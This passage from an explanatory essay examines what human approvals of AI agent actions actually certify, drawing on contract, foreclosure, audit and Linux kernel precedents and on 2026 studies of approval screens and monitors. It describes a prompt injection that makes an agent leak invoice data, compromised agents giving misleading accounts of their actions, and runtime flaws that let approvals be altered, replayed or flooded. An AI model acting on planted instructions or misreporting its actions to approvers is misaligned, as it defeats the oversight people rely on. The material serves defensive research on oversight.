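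Chabolla had passed through three ClassPass sign-up screens with notices about the company's terms. According to Hunton, a law firm, the first notice told visitors that they accepted the terms by pressing either "Continue" or the button for joining through Facebook. In February 2025 the court ruled two to one that the terms did not bind her. Fenwick's *That's a Wrap* reports that the judges criticised the notices' small grey print, their position outside the normal path through the sign-up page, and wording that did not match the button. Repeating the notice did not help ClassPass. Frankfurt Kurnit quotes the court as saying that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one".

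The same court reached a similar result in *Godun v. JustAnswer* that April, though Fenwick notes that one judge urged it to reconsider its approach. Other judges may be less strict. A 2026 post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?*, discusses another lawsuit against ClassPass, over credits that customers could not redeem. The judge in that case seems to have been more willing to accept the company's sign-up screens.

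Even under the strict approach, a company can bind people who read nothing, as long as it puts a prominent link to the terms beside a checkbox marked "I agree". Courts can refuse to enforce outrageous clauses, and would refuse NameDrop's claim to a user's child. For ordinary clauses, they treat the click as agreement because somebody has to bear the consequences of unread terms. This justifies holding the user to the contract, but it doesn't show that the user understood the terms or that they are fair. A release note that reports a click on "Acknowledge" as "human reviewed" similarly treats a reason to hold someone responsible as evidence that they understood what they approved.

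### Affidavits about files that nobody had opened

An affidavit is a written statement that its signer swears is true. In many American states, a lender has to go to court to foreclose on a house. The mortgage company would file an affidavit from an employee who claimed personal knowledge of the loan, including how much the borrower owed. Unless the borrower disputed it, a judge could rule on the documents without hearing from the employee, so the court was relying on the employee to have looked at the records.

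In 2010 a lawsuit in Maine drew public attention to how companies produced foreclosure affidavits, according to *Rampant, Pervasive Fraud* by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer advocacy group. It describes employees blindly signing hundreds or even thousands of them, which became known as "robo-signing". The major mortgage companies soon acknowledged the practice, according to a State of Connecticut settlement summary. People had signed thousands of affidavits without checking whether the sworn statements were valid or accurate. Several national banks then stopped foreclosure filings and sales until they could correct the problem.

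In 2012 the attorneys general of 49 states, the Justice Department and the Department of Housing and Urban Development reached a $25 billion settlement with the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures. The servicers were Bank of America, J.P. Morgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Ally Financial. It was the largest joint federal-state civil settlement at the time. *Feds Announce $25B Foreclosure Abuse Deal* (Kim, 2012) reports that about $1.5 billion of the money was for some 750,000 borrowers who had lost their homes, which works out to roughly $2,000 each.

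HUD says the $25 billion agreement also covered other violations, such as deceptive practices in offering borrowers easier loan terms, so the figure doesn't measure the harm from robo-signing alone. The scandal also doesn't show that most of these borrowers had kept up their payments, because an employee who read nothing could still swear to the right figure. But the judge had no way to tell which figures were right.

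The affidavit falsely stated that the signer had personal knowledge, so the judges who believed it were not over-reading it in the way that the online shop's manager over-read "human reviewed". More precise wording would not have helped them, because the affidavit was already precise. That precision did help investigators afterwards. Unlike an engineer's click on "Approve", a sworn claim to know a loan file is specific enough to disprove, by showing that the employee never opened the file.

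### The audit expectation gap

Auditors normally examine the accounts they sign for, and the misunderstanding is mostly about what their opinion covers. An ordinary audit opinion is a judgement that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning no error or fraud large enough to influence people who rely on them. The auditor reaches it by testing samples and questioning estimates, not by checking every transaction. The opinion does not cover whether the business is well run or worth investing in.

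Many people expect an auditor to find all fraud and warn whenever a company is about to collapse. Accountants call the difference between what the public expects and what an audit delivers the *expectation gap*. A SOC 2 report is also an accountant's opinion, so customers who receive one can also expect too much of it.

Auditors are sometimes at fault, as well as the people who over-read their opinions. KPMG gave the British construction company Carillion a clean opinion in March 2017, and Carillion collapsed the following January. Anyone who took the opinion as a promise that the company would survive misread it. But the UK's audit regulator later fined KPMG £21 million for failures in its Carillion audits, so even people who understood what an audit covers got less than they were entitled to expect. Agent approvals can fail in both ways at once, when a reviewer skims a change and a manager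 then treats the approval as a safety check.

Accountants also distinguish two levels of assurance, which differ in how much work stands behind the conclusion:

- **Reasonable assurance** is the aim of a full audit. It is a high level of assurance but not an absolute one. The auditor gathers enough evidence to state positively that the accounts are fairly presented.
- **Limited assurance** comes from a review, which companies often use for half-year accounts. The accountant mainly questions managers and looks for figures that do not fit together. The conclusion is worded negatively: nothing has come to the accountant's attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong.

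The value of a negative conclusion depends on how thoroughly the accountant looked for problems. When auto mode's classifier allows a command, the result is closer to a negative conclusion than to a positive one.

### Signatures that state their meaning

Some professions try to prevent these misunderstandings by putting the meaning of a signature in the record. In the United States, drug and medical device companies keep many of their records under rules from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under section 11.50 of the FDA's regulations, which appears in the eCFR's *Signature manifestations*, an electronically signed record must clearly show three things:

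1. the signer's printed name;
2. the date and time of the signature;
3. its meaning, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship.

The same details must appear on every display or printout of the record. A program therefore can't pass on the name and drop the meaning, as the online shop's log did when it stored "Acknowledge" as "approved".

Labelling a signature with one word, such as "review", may still be too vague, because each signer can assume that somebody else checked the calculations. A reader of the trade magazine BioPharm International asked for help after an auditor criticised documents signed by as many as ten reviewers. The company had given their names and titles but not what each was responsible for reviewing.

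The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, uses separate tags instead. Contributors send in changes as patches, and the kernel's guide to submitting patches defines several tags that people can add to them:

- **Signed-off-by** certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code under its open-source licence.
- **Acked-by** records that somebody, often the person in charge of the affected code, accepts the patch. It may apply to only part of it.
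- **Reviewed-by** means that somebody carried out a technical review and considers the patch ready to include. The guide adds that the reviewer does not guarantee that it will work in any given situation.

"Signed-off-by" is probably the easiest tag for outsiders to misread. In everyday English, signing off on something means approving it, but the tag mainly concerns the right to contribute the code.

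### The kernel's rule for AI-assisted patches

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding "Signed-off-by" tags because only humans can legally certify the origin of the code. The person submitting the patch must review all the AI-generated code, take full responsibility for it and add their own tag. The tag on an AI-assisted patch therefore carries a duty to review the code, which the certificate of origin itself does not cover.

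A later reader can no longer easily tell which patches those are. Earlier in 2026 the kernel project had introduced another tag, "Assisted-by", for contributors who used AI, but it did not work well. About 10% of the 18,533 changes merged into Linux 7.3 by its seventh release candidate carried the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), though people believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors did not know about the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches.

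Even when contributors used the tag honestly, it conveyed little. David Hildenbrand (2026), a kernel developer, wrote on the project's mailing list that he could not tell how a contributor had used AI even with the tag, and that without it he could not tell whether they had used AI at all. Another developer asked how much AI help required the tag, since it could apply both to a patch that an AI wrote from a single request and to one that a person had then carefully reviewed. A third, Konstantin Ryabitsev, had been adding short notes on what the AI had done, such as "design, codegen, tests".

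Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that the maintainers decided to drop the requirement at a summit in Prague on 8 October. It was gone from the published rule by early November. According to an article quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want contributors to say how they made a patch, but in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers will therefore see this information, but it won't be in the code's permanent history.

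AI also takes part in the reviews. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, describes a bot called Sashiko that reviews kernel patches, and a setup in which several AI models examine each patch to filter out one another's false findings. Someone who adds "Reviewed-by" after going through such findings may have done a different kind of review from someone who worked through the code without them, but both add the same tag.

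A second review can still be useful, whoever does it. In October Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, submitted ten patches based on work that Claude Code had written and reviewed under his direction. According to Slashdot, reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that depends on the order of events.

### Whether readers understand better

Auditors have gone furthest in standardising their wording. International standards prescribe much of the text of an audit report, including a statement that reasonable assurance is not a guarantee that an audit will always detect a material misstatement. Because the phrases are the same every year, departures stand out. When an auditor writes that the accounts are fair "except for" one matter, a practised reader knows exactly where to look.

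It is less clear whether the wording helps ordinary readers. Like a familiar consent request, a disclaimer that appears in every report may be easy to ignore.

Nobody seems to have properly tested the FDA rule or the kernel's review tags by comparing readers who see a signature's stated meaning with readers who see only the signature. The case for them rests on more modest benefits. An inspector who sees the word "review" beside a name can ask what that person reviewed, and a maintainer can treat an Acked-by differently from a Reviewed-by. Both benefits depend on readers knowing the definitions. The failure of "Assisted-by" also shows that readers can't infer anything from a missing tag unless people reliably add it when they should.

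### Where the comparison with agents fails

In most of the older cases, each person signed far less often than a developer approves an agent's actions. Someone might accept a handful of website terms in a month, and an audit partner signs an opinion on each client's accounts once a year. Robo-signers signed thousands of affidavits, but signing was the job their employers had given them. A developer gets a stream of permission prompts while trying to do other work, so approval fatigue sets in during tasks that nobody thinks of as signing.

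People also had more time to notice a bad signature. A foreclosure could take months, and in that time the borrower could object, a judge could ask questions, or the bank could halt the sale. At Bashi AI, by contrast, a session merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds. By the time anyone asks what an approval meant, an agent may have deployed the change, and other agents may have built on it.

The largest difference is that the next reader of a sign-off in an agent pipeline may be a program that acts on it immediately. A judge who doubts an affidavit can call the signer to testify, and an investor can ask what the auditors tested. The online shop's deployment agent had no step for asking what the engineer had seen.

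This difference can also help a company. An investor who has seen an audit report's standard paragraphs many times may skip them, but software can check the same field on the ten-thousandth approval as strictly as on the first.

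## Whether screens and records can keep an approval's meaning clear

Software can check an approval field strictly, but the field is only as reliable as the decision it records, which depends on what the person saw. A permission prompt usually shows only the agent's next step, so even someone who reads every word can miss a harm that earlier steps have set up.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has an agent check a batch of supplier invoices and email the results to an outside auditor, who may receive "summary totals only". The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the email tool and approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but the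 file contains data that the user said not to send.

This is a cumulative violation, which is visible only when someone connects the request with earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to a banned recipient, is visible in the request itself. Binding does not prevent cumulative violations, because a signature tied to this exact file and recipient would still let the invoice rows go to the auditor as approved.

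To find such violations, software has to track where the data in each file came from. Let L(z) be the set of sources behind a file z. If the agent writes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, Hossain and colleagues' monitor makes the new file inherit all of their sources:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The data therefore stays linked to the raw invoices however often the agent copies it. A file of totals would inherit the same link, so the monitor also has to check how the agent produced the file. The monitor returns a verdict of allowed, violation or unknown. It returns "unknown" when the record of sources is incomplete, so that missing evidence is not treated as safe.

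### A screen organised around consequences

Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen on top of this monitor and called it the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It follows four principles:

1. **Restate the user's intent.** The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so the reviewer does not have to remember it.
2. **Bind to the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from the monitor's own record and never from the agent's description. The software checks again if any of them changes after the review.
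3. **Compose the consequence.** One statement combines the pending action with the earlier steps that matter.
4. **Keep every claim checkable.** Each statement links to the recorded events behind it, and gaps in the evidence appear as gaps.

For the invoices, the statement above the buttons begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It adds that sending the file would transfer it to the auditor. The reviewer has to compare the statement with "summary totals only" and decide whether the email is a violation, because the screen does not label it as one.

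The researchers tested the design with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, each of whom used one of four screens. Each volunteer answered 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules, for 960 decisions in total. The last column of the table uses Bayes' rule, as with Anthropic's testers, to show how much an approval changed the odds that a request was unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Multiplier |
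|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 0.60 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 0.48 |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 0.37 |
| The ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 0.28 |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. The full log and the ledger contained the same information, so the difference between them measures only the value of organising it. After statistical adjustment, volunteers with the ledger approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than those with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may be considerably better or no better.

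The extra detail had drawbacks. Volunteers approved 103 of 120 harmless requests with the ledger, compared with 110 with the short description. They also typically took about 17 seconds longer to decide, which would add nearly an hour a day for a developer who answers 200 prompts daily. In real work, unsafe requests are also much rarer than one in two, and people may stop opening the evidence after seeing dozens of harmless statements in a row.

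The ledger gave no advantage over the log on violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with each. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain data that passed through several files, and that a small diagram might work better.

The volunteers also saw only correct statements, but a real monitor makes mistakes, and a reviewer is unlikely to catch a violation that it doesn't show. In separate tests, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. When the researchers withheld part of the agent's activity record, the monitor caught 51 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 69 when it had the full record.

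When the monitor blocked every violation and every "unknown" without a reviewer, one agent carried out unsafe actions in six of 120 attacked runs instead of 52, and finished 100 harmless tasks instead of 104. Hossain and colleagues would have software block the clear cases and send people the unknown ones, with a note of what evidence is missing.

### Who writes the request

The ledger never relies on the agent's account of its own work, but many approval requests do, and a compromised agent can describe its action truthfully except for the harmful part. Kodathala and colleagues tested how much the source of the description matters, using 15 language models as approvers. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests designed to look somewhat suspicious, once as the agent described them and once on a card that trusted software had composed from the actual tool call.

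In one case, the agent added an extra recipient to an email the user had asked for. All 15 models approved the action when shown the agent's description but refused it when shown the card. With the card, the share of all attacks they caught rose from 0.30 to 0.98, and every model improved. Reading the descriptions more carefully could not have caught all the missed attacks, because some descriptions contained no trace of the attack.

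The models refused none of the harmless requests when they saw the agent's description, but 16% when they saw the card. Most of these refusals happened because the test used placeholder text instead of real message contents. The models objected to that text in 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. Still, the more a card shows, the more an approver can object to, including details that do not matter.

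It is less clear whether the card should also show the agent's explanation. For the language models, removing it changed at most two of 34 decisions. But Kodathala and colleagues also simulated an approver who believes whatever the agent writes. With the explanation visible, 54% of attacks got past this approver, the same share as without the trusted card. Removing the explanation reduced that to 5%. None of these tests involved people, so nobody knows whether a tired developer would behave more like the language models or the simulated approver. Hiding the explanation until the reviewer asks for it seems the safer choice.

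The researchers then audited ten agent runtimes, the software that developers use to build and run agents. They ran tests on nine and read the released code of the tenth. One had no approval feature, and some had two, so the totals vary:

- In four of the eight approval mechanisms where they could test binding, something could change the action after approval.
- In five mechanisms, an approval could count twice if somebody restored an earlier saved state of the run.
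- None of the seven mechanisms tested for flooding limited how many requests an agent could raise. In five runtimes, an agent raised 20 in a single turn.
- As the researchers read the documentation and code, no runtime produces a signed record that an outsider could verify.

A developer who adds an approval step to an agent with one of the audited runtimes, and does nothing more, may get a record that doesn't match the action that ran. These gaps are in the runtimes' defaults, and a careful team can close several of them. The audit left out Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, whose code is proprietary.

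### A budget for attention

Better screens take longer to read, so a company has to choose which actions deserve one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats the reviewer's attention as a budget that every request draws on. In Turan's simulation, the chance r that a reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on the number of requests ℓ they have already handled:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

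C is the reviewer's capacity. When C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to 25 requests, half of them after 50, and a fifth after 65 or more. Turan ran this model on 125 agent actions, chosen to include many difficult cases, and varied the share sent to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
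|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about everything was never the safest policy, because harmless requests used up attention that the dangerous ones needed. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is also optimistic. Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, and reviewers like them would gain much less from having fewer requests.

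A budget also requires a way to choose which requests the reviewer sees, and the rest go ahead unreviewed. Turan used fixed rules and a language model to score each action's risk. On these hard cases, catching every dangerous action with the scores meant sending the reviewer nearly every safe one too. The right answers were also unclear. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

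Kodathala and colleagues' simulation of an approver who grows tired shows the same trade-off. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system asked about no actions and in 35% when it asked about every action. Asking only about amounts and new payees lowered the rate slightly further, to 31%, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions the system no longer asked about. A company that cuts prompts therefore needs some other control on the actions it lets through, such as a sandbox or a spending limit.

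### Running the command before approving it

Another way to save attention is to replace a hard question with an easier one. It is difficult to predict what a build script will do, but much easier to judge a list of the files it has just deleted. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe Caper, a system that runs each command before anyone approves it:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's working environment, which has no outside network access.
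2. It runs the command there and records file changes, attempted connections and output. The agent does not see the output yet.
3. It condenses the record into a report. The typical report is 0.9 kilobytes long, compared with 62.5 for the raw record.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request. If it allows the command, the changes stay. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

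Caper supplies the information that Zhang and colleagues' lemma shows a rule needs. To test Caper, Wu, Chen and colleagues wrote 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command, which differed only in the tool's code.

| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
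|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 71.6% | None |
| The conversation, including the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicted effects prevented slightly more harm than observed ones, but the model remained so uncertain that it blocked most of the harmless twins. People who faced that many false alarms would probably start to ignore them. Observation removed nearly all of the false alarms but did not make up for poor judgement. With a weaker model as the approver, the report of observed effects cut false alarms from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

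Wu, Chen and colleagues also replaced Claude Code's auto mode classifier with Caper. On 682 other tasks, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

One of their cases resembles the online shop. A user asked an agent to run a database migration, but the migration tool also deletes three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approving model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

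Caper would have helped less at the shop. Its report would have shown the loss of the old column, but the agent meant to delete that column. The invoicing program failed the next morning, which a trial run of the command would not have covered. A command can also behave differently the second time it runs, and restoring a snapshot cannot recall a message already sent. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested language models as approvers, so their results don't show whether people would read even a short report.

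### Planted errors

A good screen lets a reviewer examine a request but doesn't show whether the reviewer did. A company can check by planting known errors among real requests and counting how many its reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also propose asking a question at important moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?", which a reviewer who hasn't read the request will struggle to answer.

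Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, want AI companies to run such tests on their own staff. They work at Apollo Research, which planted attacks to test auto mode. They would measure the share of planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the people behind them. For major decisions, such as releasing a model, they would measure how often approvers reject a deliberately flawed proposal from an agent. They write that nobody has yet run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers was similar, but it covered permission prompts in a test environment.

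Other industries already test how well their checks work. The US Transportation Security Administration inserts fake weapons into airport X-ray images to see how often screeners notice them, and clinical laboratories must process test samples without knowing the correct results.

Planted errors may also improve people's attention. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for letters that rarely appeared among similar shapes. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and someone checking an agent's mostly harmless commands is also looking for rare targets. In one experiment with 32 students, adding planted targets with feedback raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms.

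The benefit was narrow, though. In another experiment, students searched for two letters, and when every planted target was the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. So planting only destructive deletions may not help a company's reviewers spot a data leak. Realism may matter too. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that some projected weapons look artificial, which could make the method less effective.

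In such tests, the software has to stop the planted action even if the reviewer approves it, as it did in Anthropic's experiment. Reviewers who suspect a test behave differently, so the results will probably look better than their everyday performance. A company could store the team's recent catch rate beside each approval, which would be more useful to an auditor than another approver's name and would involve less surveillance than individual scores.

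An easier check uses records that companies already have. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review agents' code. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, the rate rose for 65%. The paper recommends limiting how much of the agents' work one person reviews and having someone else look again after a long run of approvals, though such a run can also mean that the code was good.

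### The danger of a convincing summary

People can come to trust a screen that explains an action clearly without checking whether the explanation is right. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their ledger carries this risk. If the monitor gets the history wrong, a short, confidently worded statement could mislead a reviewer who would have been suspicious of a messy log. They have not yet tested whether people notice a false statement.

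Evidence from similar tools suggests that many screens and records would not keep an approval's meaning clear. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display for checking an agent's steps against the task's requirements. It made users more confident, especially when they were wrong, perhaps because it showed a column of green ticks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made silent errors. They were often highly confident even when they missed the errors. Asking approvers to record how sure they are would therefore add little.

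Structured records can also mislead later readers. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a shaky decision starts to look validated once software stores it in a tidy field. A typed approval is made up of such fields, so it needs a prominent place to state what nobody has checked.

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) propose a release report that sorts each requirement by whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it or is missing, and gives no overall score. They also want the evidence to come from an agent that did not write the program. In their experiment, tests by a separate agent caught 95.4% of planted faults, compared with 85.1% for tests by the agent that wrote the code. They have not tested whether the report helps people make better release decisions.

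### A model screen and record

The screen and record below apply these ideas to the invented online shop case. Both are also invented, and nobody has tested them. The screen replaces the four-line summary and its single "Acknowledge" button.

| Part of the screen | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|
| Title | Receipt of a summary: proposed change to the orders database |
| Original request | "Move delivery status to the new column. Nothing that uses order data may stop working." |
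| What the change does | Copies the delivery status of every order into a new column, then permanently deletes the old column |
| Trial on a copy of the database | The copying succeeded. The old column is gone, and only a backup can restore it. |
| Not checked | Whether other programs still use the old column |
| Agent's explanation | Closed until the engineer opens it, and labelled as the agent's own words |
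| Effect of answering | "Your answer does not allow this change to run anywhere." |
| Buttons | "I received this summary", "Show the commands", "Raise a concern" |

Software outside the agent's control composes everything except the agent's explanation. If the engineer presses the first button, the pipeline stores this record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Kind of sign-off | Acknowledgement |
| What the engineer stated | Receipt of the summary |
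| What the engineer did not state | Understanding, permission, correctness or acceptance of risk |
| Person | The engineer's name and role, and a login that no agent can use |
| Version | Fingerprints of the screen and of the database commands |
| Material opened | Summary only; commands not opened |
| Actions allowed | None |
| Not checked | Other programs that use the old column |
| Valid until | Anyone alters the change |
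| Wording for other documents | "An engineer received a summary of this change. This was not a review." |

The last field follows the FDA's rule that a signature's meaning must appear wherever the signature does. The program that writes the release note must copy that sentence and cannot shorten it to "human reviewed". The deployment agent reads "Actions allowed: None", so it must ask someone with authority over the live database.

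That person gets a new screen that still shows the unchecked item as open. They can have an agent search the company's code for the old column's name, which would probably turn up the invoicing program within minutes. They can also ignore the item and approve the release. The record would then show that they knew about the gap, and an investigator could ask why they approved the release anyway, which is more useful than asking who clicked the button.

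The shop might also decide it doesn't need the first screen. An acknowledgement that permits nothing still interrupts the engineer between meetings and uses up some of the attention that the deletion will require. An ordinary notification would work as well, and the pipeline could request approval only when somebody has to decide whether to delete the old column.
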